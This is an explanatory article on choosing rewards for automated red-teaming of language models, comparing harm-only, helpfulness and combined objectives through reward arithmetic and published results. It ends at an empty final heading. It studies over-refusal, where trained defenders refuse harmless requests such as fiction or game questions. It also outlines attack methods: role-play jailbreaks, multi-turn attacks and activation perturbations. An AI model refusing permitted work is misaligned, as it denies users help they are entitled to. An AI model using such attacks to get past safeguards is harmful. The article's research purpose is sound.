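# Choosing what an automated red-teamer should attack: harmfulness, helpfulness or both

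## Automated red-teaming and the two ways a model can fail

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before someone hostile does. With a language model, the red team writes inputs that might make the model misbehave and checks its responses. Automated red-teaming uses a program, usually a second language model, to write these inputs. The program can try far more inputs than a group of people could, and its attacks can also succeed more often. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test in which human red-teamers and an attacking model, GPT-Red, each wrote attacks on the company's GPT-5.1, in scenarios not used in GPT-Red's training. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

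Anyone building an automated red-teamer has to decide what counts as a successful attack. The obvious choice is a harmful reply, and early work mostly looked for those. But a model also fails when it refuses a legitimate request, so a red-teamer can look for that failure instead, or for both.

### Attacker, defender and judge

The attacker, a model or search procedure, writes inputs, and the defender, the model under attack, answers them. The judge, a classifier or another language model, labels each answer, the label determines whether the attacker earns a reward, and the process repeats. In the simplest versions, the attacker writes many inputs and the developer keeps the ones that worked. In others, the developer trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to produce more of what earned reward before.

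Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built this loop at DeepMind. The defender was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, and the judge was a smaller model they had trained to spot offensive replies. With a one-line prompt and no training for the task, the attacker produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the judge's offensiveness score, raised the rate above 40%. It also made the questions less varied, with 78% containing the same word, because the attacker had settled on a pattern that worked.

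That reward measured only harm, and a manual red-teaming project from the same year shows why this is a weakness. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the researchers used these picks to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness. One of their defences generated sixteen replies, ranked them with the preference model and showed the worker only the two least harmful. This defence was the hardest to break at every model size, but it tended to resist attacks by being evasive. The researchers had already encountered this tension between harmlessness and helpfulness. They noted that "a model can simply be harmless by refusing to be helpful", and had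 trained the preference model to predict helpfulness as well.

### Finding failures and removing them

Papers differ on whether "red-teaming" includes fixing the weaknesses it finds. Ganguli and colleagues include the repair, describing red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, describes a search for weaknesses that informs a later repair. The narrower sense is more useful for choosing an objective, because one common form of repair already has its own name, adversarial training, in which the developer trains the defender on inputs that an attacker has made to defeat it.

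If an attacker is used only to find failures, people can notice when its list of failures is lopsided and look for other kinds. Under adversarial training, the same lopsidedness can pass into the defender's behaviour, so the attacker's objective deserves more thought.

Developers have often attacked a fixed model, retrained it on whatever attacks worked, and then attacked it again. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that this leads the attacker to specialise in exploits that no longer work, while the defender stays a step behind. Their system, Self-RedTeam, trains attacker and defender together, as does the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI combined elements of both approaches. It trained GPT-Red against a collection of defenders that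 were learning at the same time, kept the finished attacker in-house, and then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

Developers can also fix failures without retraining the model. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's Anvil, which uses the company's model Claude to search for ways past its models' defences and to design better safeguards.

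### Four cases and two errors

A request is harmful or benign, and the defender answers it or refuses. That gives four cases, two of them errors.

| | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Error: harmful answer | Correct |
| **Benign request** | Correct | Error: over-refusal |

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs a request about killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, with one about killing a person. A defender that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong. In the paper's tests, the original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model without safety instructions refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones.

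How much harm an over-refusal does depends on who is asking. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and network defenders, who need the same knowledge as attackers. Their team at Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, therefore counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. It also has graders rate the request before they read the reply, because a request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one.

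The table simplifies in two ways. First, it places the harm in the request, but some of the offensive replies that Perez and colleagues collected were answers to inoffensive questions. A judge can catch such cases if it labels the request and the response separately. The judge in Self-RedTeam labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Second, the table treats refusal as all or nothing. Röttger and colleagues needed another label for partial refusals, and a safe completion, which gives as much help as is safe, fits neither column well.

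### What it means to attack helpfulness

The phrase has two meanings, and people who use it do not always say which they intend.

An attacker can try to provoke over-refusal. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) treats this as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its users. The attacker uses adversarial prompts or poisoned training data to make a safeguard mistake legitimate requests for dangerous ones and block them. This denies users help without producing any harmful text. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker does something similar one request at a time. It rewrites a harmless request to look suspicious and scores if the defender refuses.

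The other meaning is to spoil the quality or completion of a task. The defender may not refuse at all, but instead answer badly or, if it is an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), abandon the job halfway. Researchers who study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, measure this with utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. *RAISED* (2026) reports it alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that stops calling tools or quits early gives an attack fewer openings and so looks robust while failing its user. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also holds that spotting the injection is not enough if the task remains undone. In these studies the attacker usually wants the agent to take a specific action,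 such as disclosing data. The researchers measure ruined tasks as a side effect, and the attacker gets no credit for them.

Which meaning applies depends on what the judge rewards. A judge that credits the attacker for any unhelpful answer, rather than only for refusals, encourages it to make the defender produce garbled text. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn that if the attacker's reward is simply the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. That is a real failure, but it teaches the defender little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

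### Three objectives, and what they leave open

A harm objective rewards the attacker only for eliciting harmful answers, and a helpfulness objective rewards it only for making the defender refuse or fail legitimate requests. Either objective alone can fail to penalize a bad defender, because a model that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, and a model that answers every request never refuses a legitimate one. A combined objective rewards the attacker both for harmful answers to harmful requests and for refusals of benign ones.

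An attacker with a combined objective needs both harmful and benign requests to work from. Liu and colleagues give it seeds, which are plain requests already labeled as harmful or benign, with half of each. The attacker must preserve each seed's intent when rewriting it, whether it is disguising a harmful request or making a benign one look alarming.

What the defender learns also depends on its reward and training data, which the developer chooses separately. GPT-Red, for example, earned reward for eliciting a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, while the defenders in the same runs earned reward for resisting the attack and for completing their original tasks. OpenAI reports that its targeted tests found no over-refusal in the resulting model, though someone who knew only the attacker's reward might have expected the defenders to learn to do as little as possible.

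Training data can matter just as much, even when the defender has no reward. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a procedure that disguises plain requests, both harmful and benign, using tactics taken from real users' conversations with chatbots. The researchers then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate example answers from different selections of the resulting dataset. The copy trained on both harmful and benign prompts refused 1.6% of disguised but harmless test requests, while the copy trained only on harmful prompts refused 54.4%. Disguised harmful requests succeeded only slightly more often against the first copy (1.7%) than against the second (0.2%). The disguising procedure was the same for both copies, so the difference came from the choice of training data.

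### Counting both errors

Two rates cover the two errors:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Lower is better for the defender.
- **Benign compliance** is the share of harmless requests that the defender answers. Higher is better. Some papers report its complement, the refusal rate on benign requests, so the 1.6% above corresponds to a benign compliance of 98.4%.

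Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the judge works. Lin and colleagues note that some studies search the reply for stock phrases of apology to decide whether an attack succeeded, while others ask a language model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that, under phrase-matching, the allowed reply length can by itself change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments). Labels can also mislead, as in the main results of Liu and colleagues, where one column headed "ASR", the usual abbreviation for attack success rate, measures compliance with benign requests, so a higher figure is better.

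The same few public datasets recur throughout this research. HarmBench tests whether attacks can elicit 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. XSTest contains 250 harmless one-sentence prompts of ten types that look unsafe, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains about 262,000 prompts with model answers, divided into plain harmful, plain benign, disguised harmful and disguised benign.

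HarmBench has no harmless requests, so it cannot measure over-refusal. XSTest can, but only for undisguised questions, and the Llama 2 experiment suggests that this misses a lot of over-refusal. The copy trained on all the data refused 8.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the copy trained on the harmful part alone refused 10.0%. On WildJailbreak's own held-out prompts, where the harmless requests looked like attacks, the same two copies refused 1.6% and 54.4% of those requests.

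## What each objective rewards, worked through in numbers

This small worked example shows which useless defenders can do well under each objective. We score every response the defender gives and find which behaviors have the highest average score. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

The defender's score has two terms. The harm term is +1 if the response is not harmful and −1 if it is. The refusal term is +1 if the defender refuses a harmful request or does not refuse a benign one, and −1 otherwise. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker has no incentive to look for behaviour that doesn't lower the defender's score.

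Self-RedTeam's reward has this form. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms for a separately trained attacker and defender, and includes the refusal term to stop the defender from refusing everything.

### The score for one response

| Request | Response | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | **+2** |
| Harmful | Harmless non-refusal | +1 | −1 | **0** |
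| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | **−2** |
| Benign | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | **+2** |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | **0** |

A harmless non-refusal, such as a safe completion, earns only 0, even though it may be the best reply available.

The defender loses 4 points by giving a harmful answer instead of refusing, and 2 by refusing a benign request instead of helping. The table omits a rarer case, a harmful reply to a benign request. That would earn −1 and +1, so under this reward it scores no worse than a refusal.

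### Where useless policies tie with good ones

Suppose half the requests are harmful and the defender follows one of three fixed policies. A defender that discriminates perfectly refuses every harmful request and helps with every benign one, earning 2 each time. A defender that always refuses earns 2 on harmful requests and 0 on benign ones, for an average of 1. A defender that always complies earns −2 on harmful requests and 2 on benign ones, for an average of 0.

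The next table repeats the comparison with narrower scores. The last column scores only benign requests, with +1 for not refusing and −1 for refusing.

| Policy | Both terms | Harm term alone | Benign requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect discrimination | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Always comply | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the objective counts only harmful responses, a defender that refuses every request ties with a perfect discriminator, which refuses exactly the harmful ones, because a refusal is never harmful. The attacker earns nothing against either defender, so its reward doesn't distinguish them. If the objective counts only refusals of benign requests, a defender that complies with every request ties with the perfect discriminator. If the objective counts both, the perfect discriminator scores strictly better than either of these useless policies.

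When refusing everything ties with a useful policy, the reward gives training no reason to prefer the useful one, and refusing everything is easier to learn. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a close match to the harm-only case, in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on harmful requests. The model received a reward of 1 when a judge labelled its response safe and 0 otherwise. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, its refusal rate on the test set rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set contained 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones, so a model that refused every harmful request and no benign ones would have refused about 90%. If the reported rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 134 of the 210 benign requests, or 64%. With a reward that also scored helpfulness and penalized all refusals, the refusal rate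 was 5.3%.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same collapse while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety. In early runs with only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the reward quickly reached its ceiling, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests.

The harm term can favour the worse of two models. The two Llama 2 copies from the WildJailbreak experiment show this if we assume an equal mix of disguised harmful and disguised benign requests and count every response as either a refusal or an answer of the expected kind. The harm term gives 0.983 to the copy trained on both kinds of prompt and 0.998 to the copy trained only on harmful prompts, even though the second copy refused over half of the benign requests. With both terms, the first copy scores 1.95 and the second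 1.45.

The refusal term alone would also rank perfect discrimination first, because it covers both harmful and benign requests. But it cannot distinguish a harmless non-refusal from a dangerous answer. The harm term adds that distinction and increases the penalty for dangerous answers.

### The one-third threshold

Which of the two useless policies scores higher depends on the share of requests that are harmful, p. Always refusing scores 2 on harmful requests and 0 on the rest, for an average of 2p. Always complying averages −2p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 4p. The two averages are equal when 2p = 2 − 4p, so p is one third.

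| Harmful share | Always refuse | Always comply | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | −1.6 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | −2 | 2 |

When more than one third of requests are harmful, refusing everything gets a higher reward than answering everything. The threshold is below one half because a harmful answer loses twice as much reward as an over-refusal. In general, the threshold is the loss from an over-refusal divided by the sum of the two losses, here 2 ÷ (2 + 4).

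An equal mix of harmful and benign requests favors always refusing over always complying. Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both start from this mix, at which always refusing earns 1 and always complying earns 0. A team would need two benign requests for every harmful one for the two policies to earn the same reward.

That does not make one third the correct mix, because a defender that can always tell harmful requests from harmless ones earns 2 whatever the mix and has no incentive to over-refuse. The threshold matters when the defender can't reliably tell them apart. If it thinks a request has probability q of being harmful, refusing earns 2q on average and answering earns 2 − 4q, so it should refuse when q is above one third.

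The share of harmful requests in the whole training set can differ from the share among requests of a particular kind. Imagine a training set with 1,000 harmful requests, 800 of them presented as fiction, and 1,000 benign requests, 100 of them presented as fiction. If the defender notices only the fictional framing, a fictional request is 89% likely to be harmful, and refusing is the better choice. Adding another 1,000 benign requests with the same proportion of fiction would lower the overall harmful share to one third, but a fictional request would still be 80% likely to be harmful. The team would do better to add benign requests that are all presented as fiction. Adding 1,500 of these to the original set would lower the probability for fictional requests to one third.

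*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this reasoning, though its models learned by imitating example answers rather than from rewards. It reports that adding ordinary benign instructions to the training data still left strong over-refusal. Benign examples built around cues from the harmful training data gave a better balance. The word "inject", for instance, can signal an attack but is also normal in database work.

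The table also shows why a team should not judge a training run by its average reward. With 90% harmful requests, a defender that refuses everything earns 1.8 out of a possible 2. With only harmful requests, it earns the full 2 and again ties with a defender that refuses only harmful requests, even though the reward has both terms.

Kim and colleagues varied the harmful share of training prompts, using five mixes from 10% to 90% harmful. More harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more. They used a different reward, which scored responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless ones for completing the task. If both scores ranged from 0 to 1, the two errors would lose the same amount of reward and the threshold would be one half. The threshold depends on the reward, so a team using a different reward has to calculate its own.

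### What the arithmetic leaves out

The threshold comes from comparing rewards, so it does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, yet the model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *DataRx* (2026) found that safety gains generally came with more over-refusal. With one dataset, a few safety examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

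An equal mix of harmful and benign prompts does not guarantee balance in supervised training either. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on difficult harmful prompts, with and without an equal number of benign prompts that resembled attacks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the benign prompts cut refusals on two sets of harmless, attack-like requests from 74–84% to 30–51%. But the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in the version that used the hardest prompts.

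In reinforcement learning, the defender's starting behaviour also affects which prompts it can learn from. A common method, GRPO, generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. If all the responses earn the same reward, the defender learns nothing from that prompt. *CHASE* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving benign prompts out of its defender's training, since the original model already answered them well and they produced almost no training signal. This reason holds at the start of training, but if training on harmful prompts later makes the defender refuse benign ones, the benign prompts would then produce a useful signal, and a run without them could not correct those refusals.

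Two models can also respond very differently to the same reward and mix. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B with a version of Self-RedTeam that left out the private reasoning step. Both models complied with more than 98% of disguised benign requests before training. Afterwards, Qwen complied with 94.8% and Llama with only 52.8%.

Many training methods also subtract **a penalty for changing too much**. It is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A coefficient scales the penalty. Liu and colleagues used 0.01 and Kim and colleagues used 0.001. The penalty tends to discourage blanket refusal in a model that was helpful to begin with, but it could also preserve a bad habit the original model already had. When 90% of requests are harmful, always refusing earns only 0.2 less than perfect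 discrimination before the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, always refusing would score higher overall if its divergence were more than 20 units smaller.

The averages don't measure **generalisation** because they cover only the requests used in training. Wen and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B defender on plain requests, with no attacker to disguise them. Its compliance with plain benign requests from XSTest rose from 94.0% to 99.6%, but its compliance with disguised benign requests fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. With the full method, in which the attacker rewrote both harmful and benign requests, compliance with disguised benign requests was 96.8%. The paper's main text describes the plain training requests as harmful only, but an appendix says they included benign ones, which fits the XSTest result better.

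**Judge error** changes the payoffs. Suppose the judge mistakes 10% of benign requests for harmful ones. The defender then earns 2 for refusing those requests and 0 for helping with them. With an equal mix of harmful and benign requests, the score for perfect discrimination falls from 2 to 1.9, and the score for always refusing rises from 1 to 1.1.

Judges misclassify responses too. In a test reported in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judge identified 98.4% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals. A helpful defender would lose 2 points if a judge made that mistake on a benign request. Judges also differ in what they classify as harmful. The same report found that another judge, WildGuard, matched the labels in one dataset well but was too strict for a second.

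Answer quality does not affect the score. For a benign request, the reward checks only that the response is harmless and is not a refusal, so a vague or mistaken answer earns the same 2 points as a good one, even though the first table calls the best response "helpful". Liu and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after training on the game alone, but was 38.1% when they also trained the model to imitate answers written by its original version. The reward was probably not the only cause of the drop, because the version without private reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7% even without the imitation training.

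## Attacking harmfulness alone

A harm-only attacker gets no reward when the model refuses, even if the request was ordinary. This suits a developer who wants to know whether anyone can get a dangerous answer out of a model. Its attacks are less well regarded as training data, because several papers report that defenders trained on them start refusing harmless requests. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from researchers testing a competitor's method.

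### Setting up the attacker

The attacker starts from a harmful seed and rewrites it. Rewarding any reply that isn't a refusal would be a mistake, because the attacker could drift towards a harmless question and collect its reward for an innocent answer. *CHASE* therefore multiplies two scores:

attacker's reward = bypass score × intent score

The bypass score is 0 if the defender refuses. Otherwise it is the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing. For the intent score, a separate judge rates from 0 to 1 how fully the answer fulfils the request in the seed. The final score is the product of the two, so a specific and convincing answer to the wrong question scores close to 0. An answer rated 0.8 for specificity, 0.6 for convincingness and 0.5 for intent gets 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35.

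The CHASE attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw no examples of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). It had to find its own by trial and reward, and it settled mostly on fiction and role-play.

AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, scores the attacking prompt as well as the defender's reply. An attacker that almost always failed would learn little from the reply scores alone. AdvGRPO can also spread an attack over several turns, with the attacker reading each reply before writing the next message.

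An attacker can be trained without reinforcement learning. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used imitation instead. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the variations that drew unsafe replies.

### Testing whether a dangerous answer is obtainable

An attacker that targets only harmfulness is the right choice when a developer needs to know, before releasing a model, whether someone could get usable weapons instructions from it. How often the model refuses chemistry homework doesn't affect the answer, and any effort the attacker spent provoking refusals would leave less for finding those instructions.

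A single success proves that the answer is obtainable. A failure proves much less, since the attacker may simply have been weak. Bullwinkel and colleagues show how much this matters in their attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where they trained the attacker and left the defender alone:

| Attacker | Success on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained, one message | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained, one message | 69.5% |
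| Qwen2.5-7B, trained, up to five turns | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained, up to five turns | 91.0% |

All rows are for the same model, GPT-4.1. A tester who stopped at the first row would have estimated an attack success rate less than a third of the best attacker's.

Removing a model's safety training was not enough to make it a good attacker. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusals succeeded on only 14.0% of the behaviours with one message, because such a model writes attacks when asked but hasn't been trained to find ones that work. The trained 14B attacker also did well against three smaller models that weren't used in its training, with success rates between 82% and 93% over several turns. A developer can therefore train an attacker against one model and reuse it on others.

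### Does training on the attacks cause over-refusal?

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training. After latent adversarial training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless questions (0.4%), down from 92.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

In latent adversarial training, the attacker doesn't write text but changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts with a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal. The attacker leaves the request as it is and searches for the change to the activations, up to a fixed size, that makes the harmful answer most likely. With that change in place, training adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more likely and the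 harmful answer less likely. The attacker targets only harm. To protect ordinary behaviour, the researchers either mixed in training on benign conversations or penalized the model for changing its predictions on them.

Their own results show almost no over-refusal. Llama 3 8B complied with 100% of benign requests before training and 99.8% after it. The success rate of an attack that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. However, GPT-4 wrote the benign requests for this test, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The perfect score before training suggests that the requests were easy.

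*MixAT* (2025), which proposes another competing method, gives a second outside test. Its researchers ran XSTest on a downloadable Llama 3 8B model trained with latent adversarial training, and on a copy they trained themselves.

| Tester | Model | Benign compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, own requests | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99.8% |
| *MixAT*, downloaded model | Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 63.6% |
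| *MixAT*, retrained copy | Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 55.2% |

The downloaded model is the most informative case. The rival didn't train it, so a poor choice of settings by the rival can't explain its score. It still failed to answer more than a third of XSTest's harmless questions, which shows real over-refusal that the original test missed.

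The 0.4% is still an outlier. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune and that the choice of data, layers and size of change all matter, so a competitor's run may well show it at its worst. The same Llama model answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised benign requests, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. It may have answered these because they look less like the plain harmful requests used in this kind of training than XSTest's short questions do. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also fell from 24.7% to 9.7%, which suggests that the training damaged its answers to ordinary requests too, not just those that look unsafe.

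*CHASE* calls over-refusal "a consistent finding" for adversarial training defences in its review of earlier work, citing two papers, one of them *MixAT*.

### The same target, very different refusal rates

*MixAT* is more useful for comparing methods. It tested several versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model with little safety training, that had been adversarially trained with different kinds of attack. All the attacks aimed to elicit harmful answers. The last column below gives the share of harmful requests on which at least one test attack succeeded.

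| Attack used in training | XSTest compliance | At least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 100% |
| Optimised strings added to the request (R2D2) | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| Changes to the numbers that encode each token (CAT) | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Latent adversarial training, with a penalty for changing benign predictions | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| Persuasive rewrites plus changes to the encoding (MixAT) | 74.0% | 15.0% |

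The R2D2 model and the model trained on persuasive rewrites were equally easy to break by this measure, but R2D2 complied with 33.6% of harmless questions and the other model with 94.0%. MixAT's own model was harder to break than R2D2 and complied with more harmless questions. If aiming at harm were enough to cause over-refusal, these models' compliance rates should have been much closer.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because other teams trained the R2D2 and CAT models with their own data and settings. The attack figures also move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test used only about 40 harmful requests.

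High compliance can also mean that a model learned very little. The version with latent adversarial training kept 93.2% compliance, but for nearly every request, at least one attack still worked. Making a model more robust did sometimes reduce compliance sharply. On Llama 3 8B, the MixAT method cut it from 98.0% to 40.0%.

### Over-refusal without an attacker

Over-refusal can arise without an attacker. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) added a fixed set of safety examples to ordinary training data. A few hundred examples made the models much safer, but too many led them to refuse harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. The Qwen team's experiment with a safety-only reward also produced heavy over-refusal without an attacker.

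Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B, without using attacks, to refuse harmful requests. Its compliance with benign requests fell from 97.6% to 93.6%, compared with 96.2% when the training included attacks. The difference between the two trained versions is within the noise, but I see no sign that the attacks made over-refusal worse on this test.

Circuit breakers, another defence from 2024, also don't use an attacker. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) collect examples of harmful text and train the model so that its activations on that text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. When the model begins a harmful answer, its activations shift in this way and it can't continue. Training also penalizes any change in the activations on a second set of examples, the retain set, which covers behaviour that should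 stay the same.

In the researchers' own tests, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama.

Liu and colleagues tested circuit breakers alongside latent adversarial training and concluded that circuit breakers preserve the model's abilities but add little safety. The conclusion about safety fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose attack success rate on disguised HarmBench requests rose from 27.8% to 28.9%, but not Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate fell from 25.9% to 10.5%.

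Llama's XSTest compliance was 93.6% after training, slightly higher than before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retain set of Zou and colleagues includes XSTest, so training with their data means training on the test. WildJailbreak's disguised benign requests are a fairer check, and Llama's compliance with them fell from 98.4% to 89.2%.

Circuit breakers show that a developer can substantially reduce harmful answers with modest over-refusal if the training explicitly protects benign behaviour. They therefore can't show that harm-only attacks are safe to use as training data.

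### What the defenders earned reward for

The attackers in MART, CHASE and AdvGRPO all tried to elicit harmful answers, but the defenders learned under quite different rules. Those rules are therefore a better guide to what causes over-refusal than the attackers' shared goal.

In MART, one reward model scored each of the defender's answers for safety and another scored it for helpfulness. Ge and colleagues trained the defender only on answers that passed a threshold on both. In one of their examples, a bare refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was excluded from the training data. An answer to a question about dodging taxes scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. It said that evasion is illegal and then listed questions about lawful ways to save. The defender was therefore trained on few bare refusals, even though every prompt came from an attacker looking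 for harm.

After four rounds of MART, the share of unsafe answers on the researchers' own test fell by 84.7%, from 31.4% to 4.8%. The reward model that scored those answers had also chosen the training examples. Human raters found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness on ordinary questions was 3–4% lower in the fourth round than in the first. The researchers didn't test harmless questions that look harmful, where over-refusal usually shows up, so the results support at most a claim of little lost helpfulness. The results are also old and come from a first-generation LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters.

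CHASE and AdvGRPO are both from 2026, and both report XSTest.

| | *CHASE* | Bullwinkel and colleagues (AdvGRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Attacker's target | Harmful answers | Harmful answers |
| Defender's reward on harmful prompts | At least 0.55 for a refusal, 0 for complying | 1 minus the attack score |
| Benign material | Ordinary requests with answers to imitate, in a second stage | Plain requests with a reward for helpful answers, throughout |
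| Attack result | Average harm score 0.479 → 0.272 | HarmBench success 18.8% → 8.1% or 4.7% |
| XSTest compliance | 44.4% after training | 95.6% → 95.6% or 93.6% |

The attack results use different scales. CHASE reports the average StrongREJECT score over five attack methods that the defender hadn't trained on. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Where AdvGRPO has two results, the first is for a defender trained against a 7B attacker and the second is for one trained against a 14B attacker.

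In CHASE's first stage, the defender was trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful attacks. Any refusal earned a reward of at least 0.55, and a well-explained refusal that pointed the user to something constructive earned up to 1. This stage had no benign prompts, so nothing in the reward discouraged over-refusal. In the second stage, the defender learned to imitate a mixture of its own best refusals, refusals from another model, and helpful answers to requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The paper gives the benign share as a third in one place and a half in another.

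*CHASE* reports no refusals on 100 further Alpaca requests, but these came from the same source as the benign training data. The defender complied with only 44.4% of the harmless questions on XSTest. The paper gives no XSTest figure for the original model, though the same Llama model scored 92.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The defender's score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

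The attacker had favoured fiction and role-play, and the defender learned to refuse many prompts that resembled them. The defender answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but only 16% of similar questions about fictional characters. It answered 76% of requests for definitions, 24% of questions with figurative language and 8% of questions about safe settings such as games.

*CHASE* presents this as an acceptable trade-off, since earlier work found that 98% of jailbreaks collected from the internet involved some kind of pretence. But the defender needs to know what share of requests with pretence are jailbreaks, which that figure doesn't measure. If most people who mention a game or a story are just playing or writing, refusing them blocks many harmless requests for each attack it stops.

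To keep their defender helpful, Bullwinkel and colleagues mixed plain benign requests from WildJailbreak with the attacker's prompts in each training batch, and rewarded the defender for relevant, detailed answers to the benign ones. XSTest compliance stayed at 95.6% after training against the 7B attacker and fell to 93.6% after training against the 14B one. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

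So a harm-only attacker doesn't necessarily make the defender over-refuse. But the difference between 44.4% and about 95% can't all be attributed to the benign reward, because the two teams used different models. Under Self-RedTeam's reward, Llama became much more prone to over-refusal than Qwen when neither model reasoned privately first. CHASE and AdvGRPO also differ in their attackers and training methods.

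### How much the attacker's target explains

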